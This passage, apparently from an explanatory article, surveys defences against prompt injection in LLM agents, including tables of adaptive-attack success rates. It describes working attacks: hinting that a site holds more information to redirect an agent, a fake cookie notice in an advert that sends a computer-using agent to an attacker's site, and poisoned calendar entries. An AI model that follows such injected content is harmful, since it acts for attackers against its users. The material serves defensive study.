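| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Flash, fixed attack | Gemini 2.5 Flash, adaptive | Llama 3.3 70B, fixed attack | Llama 3.3 70B, adaptive |
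|---|---|---|---|---|
| MELON | 0% | 82% | – | – |
| PIGuard | 5% | 52% | 0% | 56% |
| PromptArmor | 0% | 30% | 0% | 41% |
| MetaSecAlign | – | – | 2% | 25% |
| AttriGuard | 0% | 7% | 0% | 10% |

Raising the limit to 500 attempts on Gemini increased the attack success rate against MELON to 90%, while the rate against AttriGuard stayed at 7%. All the successful attacks on AttriGuard aimed to make the agent visit a particular website. The attacker only had to mention that the site had more information, and the agent treated the visit as a sensible part of the user's task in both runs.

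The 7% is four cases out of 61, so the true rate could plausibly be between about 3% and 16%. This attacker also seems weaker than the original one, which beat MetaSecAlign in 96% of its cases with up to 800 attempts. AttriGuard has no proof that it would withstand a better search for attacks. However, it interferes with agents' work much less than CaMeL does. It roughly tripled the time per task, and agents completed 67% of ordinary tasks on Gemini, up from 58% without a defence, and 54% on Llama, down from 60%. Those completion rates come from a milder setting than the adaptive test used. On another model, the stricter setting lowered task completion by three points.

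### What the guarantees cover

A fixed plan guarantees which actions the agent can take, in what order and under what conditions, but not that the information in those actions is correct. Willison (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, describes an example from a paper by researchers at IBM, Google, Microsoft and elsewhere, in which a user asks an agent to email today's schedule to their boss. A hostile calendar entry can corrupt the text of the email but can't change the recipient.

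CaMeL's labels also protect some of the data, if the labels are right and someone has written a suitable policy. If a user pastes an attacker's text into the request, CaMeL treats that text as trusted. Progent does not stop an attacker from persuading an agent to buy one product instead of another, because the user did ask the agent to buy something. None of these designs can stop a misleading summary, because reading a document and reporting on it are permitted actions.

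The gap is wider for agents that operate a computer through its screen. Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, had the planner write a branching program that covers every screen it expects. These programs averaged about 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with 5 and 4 for CaMeL on AgentDojo. With this defence, the agents kept up to 57% of the performance that leading models reach without it.

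An attacker can still choose which branch of the plan the agent follows. Most plans include a step that closes a cookie notice if one appears, so Foerster and colleagues put a fake notice in an advertisement. The reading model located the notice, and the agent clicked on it and went to the attacker's site, even though every action was in the plan. A policy can easily restrict who receives an email, but clicks are harder to restrict because the same click might close a notice or delete a file, depending on what is under the pointer. Foerster and colleagues therefore expect any protection against this attack to rely on checks that work only some of the time, such as having a second model look at the screen.

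Jailbreaks lack even this boundary. A prompt injection comes from a third party, so a defence can trust the user's request and limit everything else. In a jailbreak the request is the attack, so a planner that follows it faithfully carries out the attack. Fixed rules can still stop a hostile user from taking certain actions, such as opening another customer's records. But when someone asks how to make a nerve agent, the answer itself is harmful, and the model can give it without using any tools. Whether an answer is dangerous depends on its meaning, so a classifier has to assess it. Even a blunt rule, such as refusing all chemistry questions, needs a classifier to identify them.

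### Hopes and doubts about a solution

Willison called CaMeL the first credible defence he had seen that didn't simply add more AI. In his view, a filter that catches 99% of attacks is a failure, because attackers will look for the other 1%. In the blog post *Applying Security Engineering to Prompt Injection Security* (2025), security researcher Schneier also wrote that CaMeL looked like an important advance. Narisetty and colleagues are encouraged by the example of SQL injection, where a change of design worked after better recognition of hostile input had failed.

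The design-patterns paper, however, argues that agents meant to do anything a user asks are unlikely to offer reliable guarantees as long as they depend on current language models. It recommends building agents for narrower tasks. In June 2026 Ariel Fogel, a researcher with the software-security organisation OWASP, still called prompt injection an "unresolved problem" (Poireault, 2026, *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns*).

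OpenAI took a similar view in December 2025, two months after it launched Atlas, a browser with an agent that can click and type for the user. Fortune (2025) quoted the company saying that prompt injection was "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'", much like scams on the web. But according to Gizmodo, OpenAI was optimistic that responding quickly to new attacks could keep reducing the risk. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes a program, trained by reinforcement learning, that looks for attacks so that the company can fix the weaknesses before criminals use them.

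Anthropic's figures for Claude Opus 4.5, which Narisetty and colleagues cite, show how much risk can remain in a well-trained model. In a test on coding agents, an adaptive attacker succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. If the attempts had been independent, the success rate after a hundred would have been 99%, so some cases resisted repeated attack. Still, a company whose agent can move money would probably want a limit on payments in addition to a well-trained model.

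Progent is fairly easy to add to existing agents. Shi and colleagues connected it to three widely available agent systems, one of them through a separate program that needed no change to the agent's code, and the attack success rate fell to around 1% in each. CaMeL requires developers to rebuild the agent around its interpreter. That work is easier to justify for a payments assistant with a short list of tools than for a browser like Atlas, where the user may ask for anything and the agent has to look at each page before it knows where to click.
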